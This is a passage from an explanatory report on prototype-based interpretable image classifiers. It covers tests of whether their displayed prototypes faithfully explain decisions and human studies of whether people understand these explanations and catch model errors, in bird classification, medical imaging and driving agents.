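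Removing a prototype tests whether it is necessary for the decision, but not whether it is sufficient. When two prototypes are identical, as some of ProtoPNet's are, removing one may change nothing because the other still supports the same class. Auditors should therefore remove similar prototypes together. They can also reverse the test by keeping the displayed prototypes and setting all the others to zero. With only the royal beak left, the model classifies both penguin images as royal, by 80 to 0. The reversed test therefore reveals the missing evidence in the second image. The first image passes, even though the beak alone does not guarantee its prediction.

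Some researchers remove the evidence from the image instead. *This actually looks like that* (2024) presents Proto-BagNet, which detects drusen, small deposits under the retina. The researchers first masked everything except the parts that best matched the prototypes, then masked some of those parts too. Masking the disease parts in images with drusen lowered the predicted probability of drusen by 0.42 on average, and masking the healthy parts in healthy images raised it by 0.27. The parts clearly affect the prediction in the expected direction, but an average change does not show how many individual diagnoses they determine.

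Such tests are still needed when the contributions add up exactly to the class total. Tomczyk and colleagues point out that this happens in any model with a linear last layer, whether or not the contributions describe the image correctly. In a further test of IsoPartFormer, their transformer that encodes parts separately, they replaced one part of an object with the same part from another class. On the fine-grained datasets, the new part's term favoured the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%. The terms for the other parts hardly changed. An overseer can therefore attribute a change in that model's total to the part that changed.

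### Negative weights and routes around the prototypes

The removal tests are harder to interpret when some weights are negative, because a match can then count against a class. Schlinge and colleagues' ProtoPool had about one negative weight for every two positive ones on birds. Their ProtoPNet had almost as many negative weights as positive ones on the task of naming animals' visible attributes. A display that shows only supporting matches omits those that count against a class.

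Negative evidence can even decide a case. Narayanan and Bergen describe NP-ProtoPNet, a model for detecting Covid-19 in X-rays that gives equal weight to evidence for and against each class. It may assign an image to class D mainly because the image clearly does not look like A, B or C, even if its resemblance to D is mild. A reader shown the best match for D would not learn that the decision rested mainly on ruling out the other classes.

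Still, there is a case for using negative evidence. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) describes two classes that share every feature except one, which only the first class has. If only the presence of features counts, there can be one more piece of evidence for the first class than for the second. Counting the absence of that feature as evidence for the second class corrects this imbalance. Banning negative weights makes explanations easier to read, but it can remove a legitimate reason for a decision.

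Even a prototype with a positive weight may support a different class from the one its picture suggests. In Li and colleagues' digit classifier, 14 of the 15 prototypes counted most strongly for the digit they looked like, and one for a different digit. The interface should therefore show which class each match supports and by how much.

The displayed prototypes leave more of the decision unexplained when information can reach the prediction without passing through them. PCMNet, the model from *Beyond Patches*, adds features from outside its prototype regions directly to the class totals. Its prototypes clearly matter, since removing five of them caused a loss of about 90%, but that test leaves the other route active and does not measure its contribution. Prototype language models have a similar route, the residual.

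Researchers have studied such routes, called side-channels, mostly in concept bottleneck models. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes a "bottleneck mode", in which the prediction depends on the named concepts alone. An auditor can compare its predictions with those of the full model. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calculates the concepts' share of the model's predictive power. If the concepts contribute 0.6 and the side-channel 0.2, the share is 75%. Models with almost no restraint on the side-channel fell below the paper's threshold for this share. An average can hide individual cases that the side-channel decided, so an overseer also needs to compare the bottleneck and full-model predictions for each case.

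*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) explains how the opaque side-channel can take over. If developers train both routes together on the same objective, the side-channel may quickly learn the right answers, and the interpretable route then stops learning. The paper proposes training the interpretable route on its own objective and letting the side-channel learn only what the interpretable route misses, without influencing that route's training. Switching off the side-channel then leaves exactly the model that the interpretable route would have become on its own. This makes the comparison fair, but the full model may still rely heavily on the side-channel.

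### Short explanations and complete ones

Developers have to choose between an explanation that people can read and one that guarantees the result. *COMIX* (2025) reports this trade-off in a model that compares separate features of an image with those of training images. Using more features and neighbours affects performance but makes the explanation longer. Combining all the features into a single distance may also improve performance, but the individual matches displayed then no longer determine the decision.

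*ProtoSolo* (2025) bases each class's score on a single prototype, whereas earlier networks need eight or more to explain one class. That prototype explains the predicted class's score, but the prediction also depends on the other classes' scores. If each class's score were its best similarity score, the highest-scoring prototype would be enough to explain the prediction, because no other class could score higher. But if the network weights similarities unequally, a class with a poorer match could win.

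A decision tree avoids much of the problem. In a ProtoTree with yes-or-no decisions, any image that gets the same answers along a path is assigned the same species. The short path is therefore a sufficient explanation, although its "no" steps remain hard to check.

When a model adds up scores, an interface can account for every prototype without listing them all. It can show how much each displayed prototype adds to the lead over the runner-up, and give one combined number for the rest. In the first penguin image, the royal beak adds 80 points to royal's lead over emperor, and the other four prototypes together subtract 12. In the second, the beak again adds 80, but the others subtract 102, so the reader can see from the combined number that the beak did not settle the decision. This display guarantees nothing about other images, but it is more useful than a list of 200 prototypes for checking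 a single decision.

### A guarantee covers the numbers, not their meaning

The proofs cover only what happens after the encoder. They show that certain similarities in latent space guarantee a certain prediction, whatever caused those similarities. Soria and colleagues added names such as "royal beak" only to make their example easy to follow, and training neither used nor produced them. The proof would still be correct if the "royal beak" prototype responded to pebbles.

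In the bird classifiers with car prototypes, a guaranteed explanation for a bird could consist largely of car parts.

People also cannot tell by eye which images a guarantee covers. A guarantee applies to every input with the same latent facts, but the compression experiment showed that two photographs that look alike can have very different latent representations. A guarantee for the compressed photograph may therefore not apply to the uncompressed one. To find out, an overseer has to run the uncompressed photograph through the encoder and compare the scores.

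## Test whether people understand the explanations

The checks described so far need a copy of the model but no human participants. Only experiments with people can show whether they draw correct conclusions from the pictures. Developers rarely run such experiments, as Le and colleagues' survey showed for medical imaging.

In these experiments, researchers judge that people understand an explanation if it helps them answer questions about the model correctly. Feeling that they understand it or approving of the pictures doesn't count. Researchers have used four main kinds of task.

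| Task | What people do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rating similarity | Say how alike a prototype and its matching region look | The model's similarity score |
| Telling right from wrong | Judge whether a prediction is correct, or find the correct one among several | The true class |
| Picking the output | Say which class the model chose | The model's prediction, right or wrong |
| Finding the region | Choose the part of a new image that matches a prototype | The region the model matched |

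Asking people to pick the model's output or find the region it used tests their understanding most directly, because the correct answers depend on what the model did. Asking them whether the model is right gives results that are harder to interpret. Someone can follow every comparison and still not know that the bird belongs to another species, while an ornithologist can spot the mistake without the explanation.

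### HIVE

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree and compares them with two kinds of heat map. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that marks the regions important to an ordinary classifier. BagNet is a classifier that adds up the values in its own heat map to get each class score. The researchers recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and ran 19 studies of 50 people each. Most participants knew little about machine learning.

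The prototype studies used bird photographs because few people can tell 200 species apart, and the researchers hid the species names so that nobody could answer from memory. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, they also removed the heat maps, similarity scores, weights and class totals from ProtoPNet's scoring sheet and shuffled the prototypes. They wanted people to judge the resemblances without knowing how the model had scored them.

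In the agreement task, each participant saw ten predictions one at a time, five right and five wrong, and rated their confidence in each on a four-point scale. In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers side by side and chose the correct one. With ProtoTree, they instead made the last two yes-or-no decisions in the tree, which led to one of four species. The table gives the results on birds. Its last column covers only photographs the model had classified correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

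| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct answer chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With all four methods, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. For ProtoPNet the share was 53.6%, though participants differed so much that this is statistically indistinguishable from half. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong answers. But they had no group that judged predictions without explanations, so people may just have tended to believe a computer. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, because the study hid the species names.

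The gap between the first two columns is more informative than either column alone. People believed ProtoPNet's right predictions about 20 points more often than its wrong ones, so its explanations helped them somewhat. For ProtoTree, the gap was only about 3 points.

All the distinction scores in the table are above chance, though ProtoTree's is only slightly above. When the model's prediction was wrong, people's accuracy fell sharply, to 26.4% for Grad-CAM and 32.0% for BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype models on wrong predictions. Because ProtoPNet's explanations were so complex, they limited its distinction task to four photographs, all correctly classified, and its studies still took about twice as long as the heat-map studies. The distinction results therefore provide no evidence that prototypes help people find the right answer when the model is wrong, which is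 when an overseer most needs help.

Participants also rated how alike each prototype and its matching region looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared rank orders and found no significant relation. Their p-values are consistent with a comparison of only ten data points, which could easily miss a real relation, so the ProtoTree result is stronger evidence.

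The researchers tested whether ProtoTree's poor results came from people not understanding decision trees. They showed participants a small tree that sorts fruit, explained one example and set two exercises. Participants got 86.5% right. In another version of the agreement task, people marked the first step of ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with. They scored only 52.8%, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. People could follow a decision tree, but they could not tell whether ProtoTree's comparisons were sound.

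The ProtoPNet studies support the same conclusion. On average, participants rated the similarity of prototypes at 2.9 out of 4 for the class they accepted and about 2 for classes they rejected. They evidently understood that the network picks the class with the most similar prototypes, but they judged similarity by what they could see, while the network measures it by distance in latent space.

People also overestimated their understanding. After they saw their scores, their average self-rating fell from 3.8 to 3.5 on a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". One participant, surprised to have done little better than guessing, wrote, "I thought I had a good idea of the model".

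### Objections to HIVE and a larger comparison

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise several objections to HIVE's design:

- It covered only two part-prototype models and one dataset.
- People may use a label such as "somewhat similar" differently, which makes fine-grained ratings unreliable.
- The rectangles around prototypes can mislead. A box may contain part of a bird when the heat map marks only the background.
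- Sorting the prototypes by class and hiding their scores departs from how the model reaches its decision.
- The true species served as the standard, although nothing suggested that the participants knew birds.

The objection about hidden scores is most serious for the distinction task, because ProtoPNet's decision depends on those scores. Kim and colleagues had good reason to hide them when asking for similarity ratings, but their distinction results apply only to displays without scores. Inconsistent use of the rating scale could also have lowered the correlation, which was 0.06.

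Davoodi and colleagues therefore replaced ratings with comparisons, in which participants saw two items from different methods and selected the better one, both or neither. They outlined the strongest part of each heat map instead of drawing a box around it, though the outline is still wrong if the heat map is wrong. They also screened participants with a qualification test and hidden control questions.

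They compared seven methods on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and similar animals. The methods included SPARROW, a version of ProtoPNet trained to keep its prototypes distinct and narrow, and ACE, which extracts recurring image segments but does not classify. The table shows how often people accepted a prototype as a good, identifying part of its subject, how often they found a prototype and its match alike, and how often they correctly guessed the model's output.

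| Method | Prototype accepted | Prototype and match alike | Output guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The middle column supports HIVE's finding about similarity with a different method and more data. Even for TesNet, people found fewer than half of the matches similar. For the classifiers, these were matches to the prototypes that mattered most to the decision. Yet the first column shows that people accepted almost all of TesNet's prototypes on their own, which should concern any auditor who reviews only the stored prototypes before deployment.

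Davoodi and colleagues explain how an accurate model can make such matches. A classifier only needs an image to be closer to the correct class's prototypes than to any others, even if it isn't very close to them. On the animal photographs, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with only seven prototypes, although the matches looked very different from the prototypes.

In the last column, people guessed ProtoPNet's output 96.0% of the time, which seems to contradict HIVE's distinction task, where participants chose the correct class only 54.5% of the time. ProtoPNet had correctly classified all the photographs used to test it in HIVE's task, so the correct class was also the model's output, and both tasks asked for the same answer. But the displays were very different. Davoodi and colleagues showed the ten highest-scoring prototypes in order, each with a class number and a percentage for its relative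 score. They also explained in the instructions that the model chooses according to how similar and how frequent the prototypes are.

Participants could therefore have answered by adding up the percentages for each class number, without looking at the pictures. The 96.0% shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum when they see its main terms, but not that they understand why a patch received its score.

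The researchers also used only images for which the ten highest-scoring prototypes alone gave the same prediction as the full model. For ProtoPool on birds, only 12% of decisions qualified, so its 48.8% comes from unusually simple cases. It is also hard to tell how far above chance that result is, because the number of possible answers varied and the researchers report no chance level. ProtoPool's prototypes can belong to several classes, and participants saw three class numbers for each, which probably explains much of the difficulty.

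One reason Davoodi and colleagues give for leaving ProtoTree out of this test is that HIVE had already found the model's tree structure interpretable. This overstates HIVE's result, because the 86.5% came from the fruit tree, and people scored close to chance with ProtoTree itself.

### Do more examples help?

A single picture doesn't show which of its properties the model matched. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with ProtoConcepts, which shows several training patches for each prototype so that the reader can look for what they share. Each prototype is a ball in latent space instead of a point. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so all the training patches there illustrate the prototype equally well.

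In one example, an ordinary ProtoPNet matched the throat of a male ruby-throated hummingbird to a prototype with a red throat, which suggested that the model had learned the bird's best-known feature. ProtoConcepts showed several pictures instead, and these suggested a broader feature that included the grey head and the transition from head to body. A reader who saw only one picture could easily have settled on the wrong explanation.

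Ma and colleagues tested whether people understand the explanations, with about 50 participants per model. For each of ten bird photographs, participants saw explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes and chose which class the model had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the models is statistically significant, and only the ProtoConcepts group did significantly better than chance.

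More examples therefore probably help, but people still misjudged more than a third of the outputs. The comparison also used two separately trained models, so their prototypes may have differed in quality as well as in the number of pictures. A cleaner test would compare showing one patch with showing several from the same ProtoConcepts model.

In HIVE, Kim and colleagues added three photographs of the predicted class to heat-map explanations. Accuracy on the agreement task rose by 5.3 points for Grad-CAM and 7.1 points for BagNet, but people still believed most of the wrong predictions.

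Examples can also reveal a class without revealing how the model recognises it. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2023), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues asked 15 people to play "Guess who?" with prototypes from ten classes, such as toaster, mosque and snowmobile. The players saw only the prototypes and named the class. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, compared with 10% for guessing.

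ProtoPNet scores high largely because projection takes every prototype from a training image of its own class. If a crop shows a whole snowmobile, people can guess the class even if the network responds to the snow. A ProtoTree path can include prototypes from other classes, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues remark that one path to "snowmobile" looked more like an aeroplane until the last prototype. In a separate question, only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's were judged useful for identifying their class by all 15 people. A few obvious pictures can therefore be enough for people to win the game, even if many of the others are unhelpful.

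### Performance and liking can disagree

Some studies measure whether people answer correctly, and others whether they approve of what they see. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) measured both in the same 120 people. Its model, also called DisParQ, learns 1,024 visual concepts without class labels and assigns each patch of an image to one of at most 16 of them. The researchers compared it with PIP-Net and with CFM, whose concepts depend on a model trained on images and text.

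Each participant answered 42 questions. For half of the questions, they saw several pictures of one concept and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the pictures showed the same feature. For the other half, they saw a concept next to a new image with four marked regions and chose the region that matched the concept, or "none of the above". Guessing at random among the five options would score 20%, but the researchers used a stricter chance level of 25%. The table shows how often people found the right region. PartImageNet is a varied collection of images of animals and objects with marked parts.

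| Model | All images | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |

People did much better than chance in the region task with all three models, so these concepts convey something about what the model will match. DisParQ also received the highest ratings overall, but on some datasets the ratings alone would have been misleading about how well people did the task. On birds, people rated DisParQ as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net but were not significantly better at finding its regions. On PartImageNet, they gave all three models similarly low ratings but scored 16 points higher in the region task with DisParQ than with PIP-Net.

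The region task tests whether people know where a concept is, but an overseer also needs to know how that concept affects the prediction. In DisParQ, a small transformer combines all the concepts and passes the result to a classifier, so a person can find every region and still be unable to predict the class.

Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) measured only approval in *ProtoSSL*, but their participants had relevant training. Seven final-year medical students judged prototypes from two models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One model, ProtoSSL, learned its prototypes from a large collection of unlabelled ECGs, and the researchers then assigned them to diagnoses. The other learned its prototypes directly from labelled ECGs.

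The students did not know which model was which. They judged 20 ECGs that both models had classified correctly, covering four diagnoses. They accepted 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, against 66.4% for the label-trained model. They found the match between prototype and patient convincing in 82.9% of cases for ProtoSSL and 67.9% for the label-trained model. The reported p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest this test can give with seven people, so all seven must have favoured ProtoSSL on both questions. However, their individual judgements agreed only modestly.

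The label-trained model was the better classifier, even though people liked its prototypes less. On the full test set, it scored 0.900 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients with a diagnosis above those without it, while ProtoSSL scored 0.881. Song and colleagues suggest that training with labels favours patterns that separate the diagnoses, even if those patterns are less typical of each diagnosis. If so, the less popular prototypes may accurately show what the better classifier uses, and replacing them with textbook examples would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

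The comparison does not prove that accuracy and approval conflict in general. A fine-tuned version of ProtoSSL scored 0.911, higher than either model in the study, but the students did not see its prototypes. Song and colleagues also warn that using only correct predictions may have made the explanations look better than they would in practice, and that approval is not the same as clinical usefulness.

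HIVE shows that people can value explanations they struggle to use. After the tasks, Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for participants to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. These figures measure how much people want explanations and don't show how useful the explanations are.

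### How to design a sound test

Such a test can be cheap. One of HIVE's Grad-CAM studies cost $70 for 50 participants, although designing the task and the interface takes longer. Automatic measures are a poor substitute for testing people. In HIVE's agreement studies, how well a Grad-CAM heat map covered the object was almost uncorrelated with people's confidence in the prediction.

1. **Ask what the model did.** Show the image and several candidate classes, and ask which one the model chose. Add a region-finding task to test the individual matches. Asking whether the prediction is correct is also useful, but analyse those answers separately because they depend on knowledge of the subject.
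2. **Include wrong predictions.** Make them about half of the sample and report their results separately. If a model is right 80% of the time and the sample has the same mix, a person who believes everything scores 80% without catching a single error.
3. **Fix and state the chance level.** Give every question the same number of options. With four options, guessing scores 25%. Also calculate what a simple rule would score, such as choosing the class with the most displayed prototypes. If people do no better than the rule, they may not be using the pictures.
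4. **Add a group without explanations.** HIVE could not do this because its participants would have had nothing to judge. Giving everyone the same reference photographs of each candidate class solves the problem. One group then also sees the prototypes, and the difference between the groups measures what the prototypes add. A third group could see prototypes from unrelated predictions, to test whether any official-looking picture increases belief.
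5. **Test the real display.** Keep the scores, order and number of prototypes that overseers will see. Draw images at random within the right and wrong predictions, without selecting those that a short explanation happens to settle.
6. **Recruit enough suitable people.** Radiologists should test a system for radiologists. In HIVE's distinction task for ProtoPNet, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 30 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two groups takes about 140 people in each. Asking each person more questions reduces the number, since HIVE's participants answered only four.
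7. **Ask for opinions last.** Collect ratings of clarity and trust after the performance tasks but before people learn their scores. Comparing the two shows whether people who feel confident are also right. Whether they then make better decisions at work needs a separate experiment.

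## Test whether people supervise better with the explanations

A person who can use an explanation to predict a model's output may still not know when to overrule it. Good supervision means accepting the model's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

Overall accuracy can rise while over-reliance gets worse. Suppose a person reviews 100 outputs, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, with these invented results:

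| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 12 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 81 |

With explanations, the person makes nine more correct decisions but catches seven fewer errors.

The effect of explanations also depends on how often the model is wrong. If half the outputs were wrong and the person kept the same habits, explanations would lower accuracy from 67.5% to 60%. Many experiments use such a balanced mix, so their overall scores don't apply to a model that is usually right.

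### Ten clinicians and a prototype model

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype model with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. The model, adapted from ProtoPNet, estimates gestational age (how far a pregnancy has advanced) from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head. It chooses among 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. The researchers removed its smallest weights so that four prototypes could show 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%.

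Each clinician assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. In the first stage, they saw only the image. The second stage added the model's estimate, and the third added its explanation.

| What the clinicians saw | Average error | Standard deviation between clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 23.5 days | 4.3 days |
| Image and estimate | 15.7 days | 6.6 days |
| Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 4.2 days |

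The estimates clearly helped, but the further improvement of 1.4 days with explanations was not statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

Results varied widely between clinicians. When the explanations appeared, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7 days, so the trial is consistent with either a useful benefit or a modest harm. If other clinicians varied as much, a trial would need about 80 of them to reliably detect an average change of 1.4 days.

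Some of the improvement may have come from clinicians deferring to the model. One of the two clinicians who improved most agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so agreeing more often would by itself tend to reduce their errors. Another clinician, who wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

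To separate deference from good judgement, Nicolson and colleagues compare the estimates each clinician makes before and after seeing the model's. A clinician who moves towards the model's estimate is relying on it, which is appropriate if that estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first one. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the clinician first estimates 220 and the model estimates 205. Moving towards 205 is appropriate reliance, and staying at 220 is under-reliance. If the model had estimated 240, moving towards it would be over-reliance.

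By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, not a significant difference. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The measure favours deference, since a person who always moves towards a model that is usually more accurate will score well without judging any individual case.

The clinicians' confidence rose slightly with explanations, but their trust in the model did not change significantly. Their willingness to use such algorithms in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale over the whole study. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as a clinician's age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital would have to try the explanations on its own staff to find out.

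One clinician complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". The pixel tests described earlier showed that ProtoPNet's displays can have this fault, so better training for clinicians would not necessarily solve the problem. A hospital should run those tests before it spends clinicians' time on a trial.

The design also makes the small improvement hard to interpret. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, and no comparison group repeated the second stage without explanations, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The participants were new to the task, because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye.

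### Nearest neighbours and matched patches

Larger studies have tested example-based explanations on people without special training. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* that heat maps helped people classify images no more than showing them the nearest training examples did. When the task was to identify dog breeds, heat maps made teams of people and AI less accurate than the AI alone.

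*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) then compared kinds of examples in a study of 709 people. Participants saw a photograph, a model's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Half of the labels were wrong. Everyone, including the group without explanations, first saw reference photographs of the predicted class. About 60 people tested each display on bird photographs from CUB, and about 60 others tested it on photographs of everyday things from ImageNet.

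The nearest-neighbour display showed up to five training images of the predicted class closest to the photograph in latent space. The matched-patch display came from CHM-Corr, a case-based model that finds the 50 nearest training images, re-ranks them by their five most similar pairs of patches, and predicts the most common class among the top 20. This display showed five images with the matched patches marked. Another group saw CHM-Corr's images without the marks.

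| Display (birds) | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Matched patches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| CHM-Corr's images without marks | 92.7% | 38.8% | 65.7% |

Three of these figures (96.3%, 92.7% and 38.8%) follow from the study's overall accuracy and rejection rates.

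People caught fewer errors when shown nearest neighbours than when given no explanation. The search picks images that resemble the photograph whether or not the label is right, so a wrong label also comes with convincing pictures. When the matched patches were marked, people rejected about 15 points more of the wrong predictions than they did with unmarked images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious when they saw the model matching bits of background. They did not test this, but an overseer would hope for that effect from a display that exposes bad reasons. People shown the matched patches still missed almost half of the errors, and they rejected more right predictions than the group without explanations.

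On ImageNet, by contrast, the group without explanations made the most correct decisions (81.6%, compared with 77.2% for the group shown matched patches and 75.8% for the group shown nearest neighbours) and was also the best at catching errors. Most people can recognise a teapot without help, so the examples may only have made wrong labels look more reasonable. But the groups judged different models' predictions on different photographs, so harder cases for some groups may explain part of the gap. The same caution applies to the bird results, though less to the comparison between marked and unmarked images, because both came from the same model.

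The study also calculated what would happen if the model decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. On ImageNet, this was on average 2.1 points more accurate than the model alone. The gain was 2.52 points without explanations and 2.53 with matched patches, so it came from dividing the work, and the explanations added almost nothing. On birds, the average gain was 0.02 points.

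Changing which examples people see can make a larger difference. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 33 people five training images of the predicted species, and showed 27 others one image of each of the five most probable species. Five images of Caspian terns can make another species of tern look like a Caspian tern, but an image of that other species gives the viewer a reason to reject the prediction.

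| Examples shown | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One of each of five species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

The second display more than doubled the share of errors that people caught and raised overall accuracy by ten percentage points. But about half of the predictions in the experiment were wrong, while the model was right on 88.6% of the full test set. If people accepted correct and wrong predictions at the same rates on the full test set, their accuracy would be about 83% with the first display and 76% with the second, both lower than the 88.6% they would get by accepting every prediction.

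In 1,000 predictions at the model's usual accuracy, the second display would lead people to catch about 31 more errors and wrongly reject about 99 more right predictions. It is still worth using if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a needless rejection, which may be the case when a rejection only means a second look at a scan. People might behave differently if errors were rarer, so an organisation should check the calculation in a trial with a realistic mix of right and wrong predictions.

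### Agents that act

An overseer of an agent, such as a self-driving car, often has to judge in advance whether the agent will handle a situation well. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and adjust to the rewards that follow. The rule an agent learns for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which adds prototypes to an already trained agent. *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco) describes how it works. PW-Net keeps the agent's encoder, and people choose example situations for each action, such as a bend in the road for steering. PW-Net uses ProtoPNet's formula to score how similar the current situation is to each example, then calculates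 the strength of each action from those scores and weights that people also set. Training adjusts only the small layers that prepare the encoder's output for each comparison, so that PW-Net imitates the original agent.

In a user study, Kenny and colleagues found that people calibrated their trust and performed their task better with PW-Net than with standard explanation methods or an unexplained agent. PW-Net's explanations describe its own decisions, which can differ from the original agent's. Borzillo and colleagues tested it on the video game Pong and found that it matched the original agent's choices about 89% of the time. If the original agent stays in control and PW-Net only explains it, the explanations are post-hoc and will sometimes describe a decision the agent did not make.

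A follow-up study, *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), tested whether people can foresee failures. Vamshi and Yang developed a way to choose the prototypes automatically, with one training example for each type of action. They then had two groups of 25 people judge an agent that drives a simulated racing car. One group saw the prototypes, and the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available.

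Both groups saw 20 situations and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. Ten came from the standard track, where the car drove safely. The other ten had new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them. The groups gave similar ratings in the familiar situations. In the unfamiliar ones, the people with prototypes gave lower, more accurate safety ratings, while the others tended to overestimate safety.

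This is encouraging, but the test was too easy to show that people understood the agent. Every unfamiliar situation ended in failure, so anyone who distrusted whatever looked unusual would have been right each time. Adding unfamiliar situations that the car handled safely would show whether the prototypes also cause false alarms. The comparison group saw no example images, so random pictures from the standard track might have worked just as well. Vamshi and Yang present the ratings only as plots and report no significance test.

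*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) used a better set of comparisons for a related task. Participants gave feedback to an agent in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, and then judged whether an update had improved its policy. They saw either no demonstration or a demonstration of the old and new policies in the same situation as before, in random situations, or in situations chosen to bring out important differences. The last kind made people significantly better at telling helpful updates from harmful ones. It also made them less likely to assume that their feedback had helped.

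The most realistic driving research explains decisions with named concepts instead of prototypes. MIT News reported in September 2026 that Kenny and researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional had published a system called CW-Net in *Nature*. CW-Net adds a step to a car's planning network that identifies concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and the planner uses them in its later calculations. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one online study had nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and a separate study had 99. The explanations improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including during surprising events in the larger study. Whether they would reduce crashes remains unknown.

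### Where examples are likely to help

Examples seem most useful when people don't know the possible answers well and the display includes a serious alternative. More pictures of the predicted class mostly give a viewer reasons to agree, but a picture of a rival class can show why the prediction might be wrong. That would explain why people caught more errors when they saw several bird species, and why contrasting demonstrations worked best in the gridworld. ProtoPNet's usual display could easily be changed to show the best matches for the runner-up class beside those for the predicted class. An overseer should test that change before adopting it, since the human studies of rival examples used whole images.

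For agents, examples may help people foresee failure by showing what the agent has learned to handle. Someone who has seen only clear road in the prototypes can notice that a red obstacle is different. The person makes this comparison by eye, so it helps even if the similarity scores are meaningless, but it offers little protection when a dangerous situation looks familiar. For example, the networks that relied on JPEG compression failed on photographs that looked ordinary.

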